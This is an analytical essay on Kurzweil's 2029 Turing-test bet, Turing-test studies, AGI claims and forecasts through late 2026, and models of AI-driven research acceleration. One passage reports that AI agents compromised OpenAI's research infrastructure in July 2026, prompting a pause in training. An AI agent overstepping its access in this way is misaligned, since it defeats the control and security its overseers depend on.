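In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, according to the public record of the wager, *Bet 1* (2002). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

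Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 but left out most of the practical details, including how long the judges should have and how much they should know. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules that he and Kapor agreed to use:

1. A committee of three people appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on the committee and together choose the third member.
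2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. This makes 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer.
3. All four candidates try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories.
4. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

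Judges and foils must not use machine intelligence to enhance their own, so a judge presumably couldn't ask a chatbot about a suspicious answer. Committee members can call for a session at any time if they raise the money. The last session is due in 2029.

Even a machine that judges could not tell from a human would often fail under the ranking rule. If the judges ranked all four candidates at random, and each named the lowest-ranked as the machine, the computer would pass a trial only 56 per cent of the time, because it has to finish in about the top half of a group of equals. The rules call for at least three trials in a session but do not state how many the computer must pass. Its chance of success would be 92 per cent if one pass is enough, but only 18 per cent if it must pass all three. The committee will have to settle this before the final session, and the loser may well complain about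 how it does so.

Kapor's strongest argument was that people learn most of what they know from experience, not from books, so a machine that had only read about human life would struggle to talk about it convincingly for two hours. He also pointed out that people have bodies, and thought that emotion was at least as basic as reasoning and that the brain was more than a computer.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called Kapor's point about experience his most compelling objection. He replied that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people and by watching them online. He expected researchers to work out how human emotion operates and copy it. He also argued that a machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass the Turing test, because it must defend an invented past while the human foils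 can remember theirs.

Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil foresaw how well a program could imitate a person after training on text alone. Language models have no childhood and no body, but they can describe a bad day at work well enough to fool strangers because they were trained on millions of people's accounts of such days. This counts against Kapor's argument but gives little support to Kurzweil's reply, since developers did not have to reverse-engineer emotion to achieve it.

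Neither man had conceded by December 2026, and the committee does not appear to have held a formal session. Kurzweil has been careful about declaring victory. In 2014 contest organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried the program and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he expected many dubious claims before a machine really passed.

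### What shorter Turing tests have found

The best evidence so far comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, they had each judge chat with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then pick the human. They ran the experiment once with 126 students and again with 158 people recruited online.

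The researchers gave some models a "persona" prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Other models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that works mainly by turning the user's words into questions.

They later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes of conversation (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). This appears to be the longest controlled test of its kind. The table combines both sets of results. A machine would score 50 per cent if judges could not tell it from a person.

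| System | Persona prompt | Length of test | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
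| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

GPT-4.5 passed by the usual standard, with judges mistaking it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Judges who could not tell the two apart would have been right about half the time, so these judges were picking up on a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who knew what such a model sounds like might use the same difference to identify the model. LLaMa's 56 per cent, which is statistically no different from chance, is closer to what Turing had in mind.

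The bet's test is harder than Jones and Bergen's in several ways. Each judge has two hours with one candidate at a time, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges had five minutes to question two. In two hours a judge can return to an earlier story and look for contradictions, teach the candidate an unfamiliar game, or keep changing the subject until it makes a mistake. Jones and Bergen's judges were students and paid online volunteers, most of whom made small talk, but the bet's committee can choose people who study language models professionally. Even a little relevant knowledge may help, since the students did slightly better than the volunteers, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus.

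Longer conversations have helped judges less than one might expect. LLaMa did equally well at five and fifteen minutes, while ELIZA did worse with more time. GPT-5 scored lower at fifteen minutes than GPT-4.5 did at five, but they are different models, so the extra time may not be the reason. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real group discussions from model-written ones and found no significant effect of length. Participants could read the discussions but not ask questions, so the result is less relevant to the bet. The bet allows two hours with each candidate, and nobody knows whether LLaMa would still score 56 per cent after that long.

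Speech is much harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best English-speaking system for a person 38 per cent of the time and correctly identified real people 87 per cent of the time. In Chinese, the figures were 37 and 70 per cent. The study tested systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were well behind the best by late 2026. The bet uses text only, so Kurzweil could win even if AI voices remained unconvincing.

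The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a pass means very little in any case, because the models relied on tricks and on people's habit of seeing intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. He points out that ChatGPT without the persona prompt lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o did lose, by two percentage points, but GPT-4.5 beat ELIZA comfortably without any persona. His broader objection is stronger, because judges were more likely to choose a candidate that made typing errors or did not know something, so the winning models did well partly by seeming less capable than they were.

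Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". When they made the bet in 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil both assumed that a machine good enough to pass would be able to do nearly everything else people do with their minds. Passing no longer implies those other abilities, so a win for Kurzweil in 2029 would be weaker evidence of human-level AI than either man expected.

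### What AI could do by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, had arrived. Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model, so neither man was a neutral judge. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test. The society, which runs an annual conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

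Astra can do mathematics far beyond most people's ability. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems chosen in 2000 as among the most important in mathematics. The problem asks whether the standard equations for a flowing liquid or gas always have well-behaved solutions. Astra then turned the proof into a form a computer could check, and verified it.

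Astra can also learn unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive worlds with no instructions, in which a player must work out the rules and the goal. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. This result makes it much harder to argue, as critics once did, that AI systems are good only at what they have seen before. However, the organisation behind the benchmark warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system is generally intelligent.

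The longest-running evidence about practical work comes from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. At the 2025 rate, it grows more than sixfold in a year. He had thought that models might reach eight hours by August 2025, but none did, and GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two.

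By April 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months. At that pace from GPT-5 onwards, it would reach about 36 hours by December 2026, nearly a full working week.

A model with a 36-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate most employers would not accept from an employee. Small error rates also compound over a long job. If a worker gets each step of a twenty-step task right 95 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, the worker completes the whole task correctly only 36 per cent of the time. People do better mainly because they notice their mistakes and correct them.

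Astra scores much lower on practical computer work than in mathematics. OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates an ordinary computer, 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Such scores are hard to compare with human ability because benchmark designers choose how hard their questions are. Few people would come near Astra's 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many academic fields. But a human mathematician who could settle a Millennium problem would rarely get stuck on routine office software, so it is difficult to place these systems on a single human scale.

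Performance also depends heavily on the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The second score seems a more reasonable measure of what the model can do, since a person who forgot every previous thought between moves would also play badly. A critic can still take the first score as a sign of fragility.

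Physical work is the largest gap. The AGI Society's list of tests includes the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra has no body, so it could attempt this only as part of a robot. Driving is a partial exception, because driverless cars already carry passengers and the operator Waymo publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with human drivers'. But a car on a mapped road deals with a much narrower range of objects than a plumber does.

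### Does this count as human-level?

Whether AI has reached human level depends on which abilities the definition includes. Kurzweil's version covers intellectual work, so the coffee test does not count against him. If the standard is a short text conversation, machines met it in 2025. By late 2026, the best models also outperformed nearly all people on hard problems with clear answers. They had not shown that they could do any given desk job as reliably as a competent employee, which is probably what most people would mean by matching humans across the range of intellectual work.

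Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose ten very different tasks to test AI, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. They agreed that success in eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus pointed to this list when Huang made his announcement. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that the mathematical task is within reach. Success on the Pulitzer task depends on the judges' taste.

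In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test". A computer would have to learn a job and do it as well as a skilled person could over several days, using the internet and ordinary office software. This test is much closer than two hours of chat to what Kurzweil's argument needs next, which is AI that can do engineering work in the 2030s.

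Other researchers would stop comparing AI with people altogether. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. There is a good practical reason to agree, since a system can be far better than people at proofs and worse at filing expenses, and there may never be a moment when it equals them. Kurzweil's 2029 date assumes that there will be such a moment, or at least a year in which most people would agree that it has come.

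### How other forecasters' dates compare

Kurzweil's 2029 date looked extreme to AI researchers for a long time. Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked large numbers of them when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022. In late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the combined answer from 2,778 researchers was 2047. That reduced the gap between their date and Kurzweil's from 32 years to 18, but 2047 is still two years after his date for the Singularity.

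The survey's definition is stricter than Kurzweil's because it requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Respondents' combined forecast for machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply was 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the gap suggests that many respondents had not thought much about either question. The 2023 results are also dated, because the respondents had not seen a model that could work on software for hours.

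Forecasts on public sites were much closer to Kurzweil's by late 2025. In October, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning his bet, on a question set by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Their median date for an AI passing a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. In November, bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, gave AI only a 52 per cent chance of passing the bet's version of the test in time (*Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*).

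The lower figure is easier to defend than it may seem. If one successful trial is enough, forecasters who give 85 per cent must be almost certain that a machine will be indistinguishable from a person by 2029. If the committee requires success in every trial, 85 per cent is far too high unless the machine seems more human than the human foils do, as GPT-4.5 did in five-minute conversations.

Metaculus also asked whether an AI could follow the instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. Forecasters gave that a 13 per cent chance of happening before 2030. Fewer people answered this question, which was much narrower, and many capable people would fail the task too. But the forecast suggests that many who expected AI to talk like a person by 2029 did not expect it to run a business as well as a very capable person could.

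The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do, and avoids the phrase "human-level". An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A more advanced milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, with which the company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

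*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered the time horizon he thought such a coder would need at 80 per cent reliability from three years to one.

The group acknowledges that this method is shaky. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They began to look instead at how much AI speeds up the engineers who use it and how quickly that speedup is growing. The new method made their forecast dates slightly earlier.

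The dates moved again in November. After METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows things down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast moved this far in three months and could move back just as quickly. They published the update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

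The table sets these answers beside Kurzweil's.

| What the forecast is about | Who made it, and when | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| A computer passes the Turing test | Kurzweil, 2002 | By the end of 2029 |
| The same, under the bet's rules | Metaculus, October 2025 | 85% by the end of 2029 |
| The same, under the bet's rules | Manifold, November 2025 | 52% by the end of 2029 |
| An AI first passes a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test | Metaculus, October 2025 | Median May 2029 |
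| A company would rather lose its engineers than its AI coders | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by 2047 |
| Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same survey, 2023 | Even chance by 2116 |

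Kurzweil's forecast is no longer at the optimistic end of the range, as some people now expect more than human-level AI soon after 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a round-up of changed forecasts, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. These later forecasters also had much more evidence than Kurzweil did in 1999.

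Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks. They read the same METR reports and one another's posts, so if ten of them change their minds in the same month, that may count as only one piece of evidence. People who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to forecast it in the first place.

Sceptics can point to a poor record of confident short-term predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracking site, had settled five prominent forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as misses. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code by then, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The one success was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five forecasts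 are too few for a statistical case, and the site picks the most publicised ones. Amodei's and Altman's forecasts also seem more early than wrong, because coding agents became far more useful and popular within months of the deadline. A delay of that length would still leave time to meet Kurzweil's date, the end of 2029.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. If he is right, the 2027 forecasts are unlikely to hold, because they assume that AI-driven acceleration will continue. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is safer because it requires only a few more years of progress at something like the recent rate, without runaway self-improvement.

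The evidence makes 2029 a reasonable date for human-level AI in Kurzweil's sense, and possibly a slightly late one. The best argument against it is that models can already do many of the hardest mental tasks but still fail too often at long, ordinary jobs to do most of them unsupervised. METR's time horizons suggest that their reliability is improving quickly. If the horizon at 80 per cent reliability stalled at a few days, Kurzweil could win his $20,000 for charity in 2029 without AI being able to do the engineering that his timetable for the 2030s requires.

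## Would human-level AI lead to runaway progress by 2045?

Kurzweil puts the Singularity sixteen years after human-level AI. In his 2005 questions and answers, he says that machines will use this time to improve their own design "in an increasingly rapid redesign cycle". But the sixteen years are the gap between a forecast about software and a separate forecast about the price of computing, not an estimate of how fast this cycle would run.

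Some critics think the sixteen years Kurzweil allows between human-level AI and the Singularity are too long, and others think they are too short. If AI systems that do research can build better ones within months, the profound change he expects in 2045 could come in the early 2030s. But sixteen years may be far too short if discoveries keep getting harder or progress has to wait for experiments, factories and power stations.

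### A simple model of self-improvement

Imagine an AI company whose researchers are all AI systems running on a fixed number of chips. When they make their software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But the next improvement is harder to find, because they have already made the easy ones. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

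Economists describe this balance with a number called the returns to research, or r. As Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r is 1 if doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of the software, and 2 if it quadruples it. When r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the effort. When r is below 1, each round yields less than the one before and the feedback fades.

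Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much adding researchers immediately speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, which is less than two because they duplicate one another's work and compete for computers.

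Forethought starts its calculation when a company can replace every human researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast, for 900 times as much mental work. Its middle estimate is that software would then improve eight times as fast as it has recently, with a range from two to 32 times. A p of 0.3 fits this estimate, since 900^0.3 is about 8. Forethought assumes a recent doubling time of three months, so the first doubling would then take about eleven days.

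The table continues from there for r = 1.2 and r = 0.32, keeping the number of chips fixed. The higher value is Forethought's middle estimate, and the lower one follows from figures that Ho and Whitfill collected.

| Doublings of software | At the recent pace | AI researchers, r = 0.32 | AI researchers, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 months | 5.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 3.2 months |
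| 20 | 5 years | Nearly 400 years | 5.5 months |

If r is 0.32, automation speeds up progress for a few months, but progress then becomes slower than it was when people did the research. The recent pace depended on companies buying more chips every year, and this calculation assumes the AI researchers cannot do that. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eleven months.

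No real system can do that, so Forethought assumes that r falls to zero as software approaches the limit of what a given chip can do. It estimates that this limit is six to sixteen years' worth of AI progress away, measured at the recent pace. Running the calculation many times with different inputs gave a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen within one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. Forethought doubts that thirty years of progress could fit into one year without a completely new approach to AI.

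### Is r above or below 1?

Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The range draws on an earlier paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of researchers was growing. It found that software was probably improving faster, which implies that r is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill made similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were also above 1, but too uncertain to rule out values below 1. The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, because one field can benefit from research in another. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision,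 and a count of language papers leaves out that work.

They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's own staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Its computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight, because it takes roughly that share of research spending. In natural logarithms, the calculation is

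r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly the threshold, but it applies to a company whose computing grows along with its staff. If computing stays fixed and only the number of researchers grows, r falls by two-thirds, to about 0.32.

Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give computing. Forethought cites interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario in which AI researchers said that they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing. That implies a weight of about 0.22, which raises r from 0.32 to about 0.9 in the same calculation. If Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds is right, the same cut should slow researchers by nearly 80 per cent. The interviewed researchers were guessing about a situation that most had never faced. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving randomly chosen researchers smaller computing budgets and measuring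 how much they still discover.

They also doubt the model itself. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but here it has to describe effort growing a thousandfold in a short time. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, although even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for an experiment to finish. It also ignores differences in researchers' ability. An unlimited supply of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would discover very little, while a few researchers far better than any human might discover a great deal.

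Naam is more pessimistic about the feedback. He calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his mind.

Another objection is that some algorithms greatly improve efficiency only in very large training runs. A design might improve efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a large one, so some apparent software progress would not have happened without more chips. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. But he thinks the effect on r is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms' progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

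Published estimates of r therefore range from well below 1 to well above it, depending on how they account for computing. They are good evidence that full automation would bring at least a burst of progress, but they do not show whether the burst would last months or years.

### Harder ideas and slow steps

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, makes the best-known case for diminishing returns to research. It compares research effort with results in several industries and finds that the same progress needed more and more researchers. The usual example, cited in OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), is that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

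Ideas for better chips got much harder to find, but the returns to research were still far above the threshold for runaway growth. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over roughly the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore came with nearly five doublings of output, which makes r about 5. But for the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort rose more than twentyfold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so r for the whole economy must be far below 1.

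Improving chips also required new factories, which took years to build and cost more with each generation. If AI supplied the researchers but nobody could build factories any faster, an r of 5 would greatly overstate how much chips would improve.

Slow steps of this kind limit progress even when everything around them becomes much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose that writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The whole job then takes

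0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56

of the time it used to, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. If code appeared instantly, the figure would rise only to 2. To go ten times faster, the researcher would need AI to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work.

Training is one of the slow steps, because a new model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms make both training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI researchers could use part of each gain to shorten the next run. They could also test more ideas on small models and choose their experiments more carefully. These replies seem reasonable for software but apply much less well to building a factory, because concrete takes just as long to set when an AI designs the building.

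People may also slow the process deliberately. Forethought's calculation assumes that a company never stops to check whether its new systems are safe or legal, but OpenAI has already done so. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also reports that when OpenAI later restricted its strongest model, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. The restrictions therefore redirected research more than they reduced it.

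### The evidence from AI companies in 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI thought it had built an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI labour for every day of their own. But people still chose what to work on, and they stepped in at least once during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, and says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

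Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined how well agents did on the tasks that researchers gave them. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. This is fast progress, but success varied widely by type of task, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. An agent can watch a training run overnight so that a researcher doesn't have to, but the pace of research is still limited by the code that agents cannot yet write.

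Google DeepMind reported less acceleration. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company had automated some of the work, but people were still involved. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

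Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the report covered. But a finding in a safety report is better evidence than an executive's interview remark about his own products.

The most detailed outside study comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of this acceleration.

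The estimate depends on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

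Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so other outsiders cannot check it. But METR, which had far better access than other outsiders, saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

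Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. One estimate from benchmark scores implied that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length of the tasks that agents inside OpenAI could do as reliably, which would make those tasks twelve minutes long. The difference is partly because the benchmark figure is for the best model from any company. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap is still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

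The twelve-minute figure probably understates what the agents can do, because some research requests are vague or impossible and a person would fail at them too. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a long time horizon on benchmarks as proof that AI can replace a researcher.

These reports suggest that AI was already speeding up research by late 2026, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at the company where it helped most. One would expect a partial speed-up like this when AI does some tasks and people still do the rest. Because it comes before full automation, it provides little direct evidence about r.

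### The argument that 2045 is too late

The people who expect the fastest progress now think that Kurzweil's date of 2045 is much too cautious. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In their most aggressive forecast, less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4 per cent. They now see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

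In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but changed his mind within three months after seeing how quickly AI advanced in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. He concluded that AI would make similarly fast progress in much of AI research.

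The comparison with mathematics is helpful but incomplete. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. Small experiments are faster, so AI could make rapid progress on ideas that work as well in large models as in small ones.

Forethought's limit implies that AI researchers would find at most about sixteen years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, before they exhausted what better software could do on existing chips. Sixteen years is also the gap between Kurzweil's dates. If these forecasters are right and software research runs away in about 2030, a complete software explosion could therefore bring the AI that people would otherwise have had in 2045 forward to the early 2030s. Further progress would then depend on better approaches or more computing.

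That would make 2045 too late by some of Kurzweil's descriptions of the Singularity. In 2005 he placed it at the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and a decade of AI progress in a single year would probably qualify. Even without an explosion, machines in 2045 will probably be extraordinary. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's first essay, is agnostic about runaway progress but thinks that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike".

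The 2005 criterion, by contrast, counts raw calculations, which better software does not increase. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045, chip price-performance would have to double about 38 times between 2030 and the end of 2045, or once every five months. That is about four times the pace that Epoch AI measures now.

Hardware engineers would have to sustain the fourfold speed-up for sixteen years. They could not reach it if more than a quarter of the time needed to develop a new chip went on steps that nobody could shorten. At four times the speed, the eight or nine years that IBM needs to bring a new design into wide use would shrink to about two, in which companies would have to perfect the manufacturing, equip the factories and sell the chips. AI that could design a perfect chip in an afternoon would shorten only the design stage. Companies would also have to overcome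 the limits on energy and chip supply that already make the criterion look out of reach on Earth.

### The wider economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argued that whether computing could cause runaway growth across the whole economy depends on how easily information technology can replace the other inputs to production. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means that a business can easily use more of one input when another is scarce.

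A small example shows how much σ matters. Suppose that output Y depends equally on thinking T and physical work P:

Y = (½T^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Thinking and physical work both start at 1, and AI then increases the amount of thinking a millionfold while physical work stays the same. Output rises about 250,000-fold if σ is 2 and a thousandfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, however much thinking the economy adds, because every product still needs physical work.

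Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was on the first path. If it were, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of national income at workers' expense, and information technology should make up a growing share of business capital. Consumers should also be spending a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest. The economy failed most of his tests, including the one for faster productivity growth. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that he thought an economic singularity was still many decades away.

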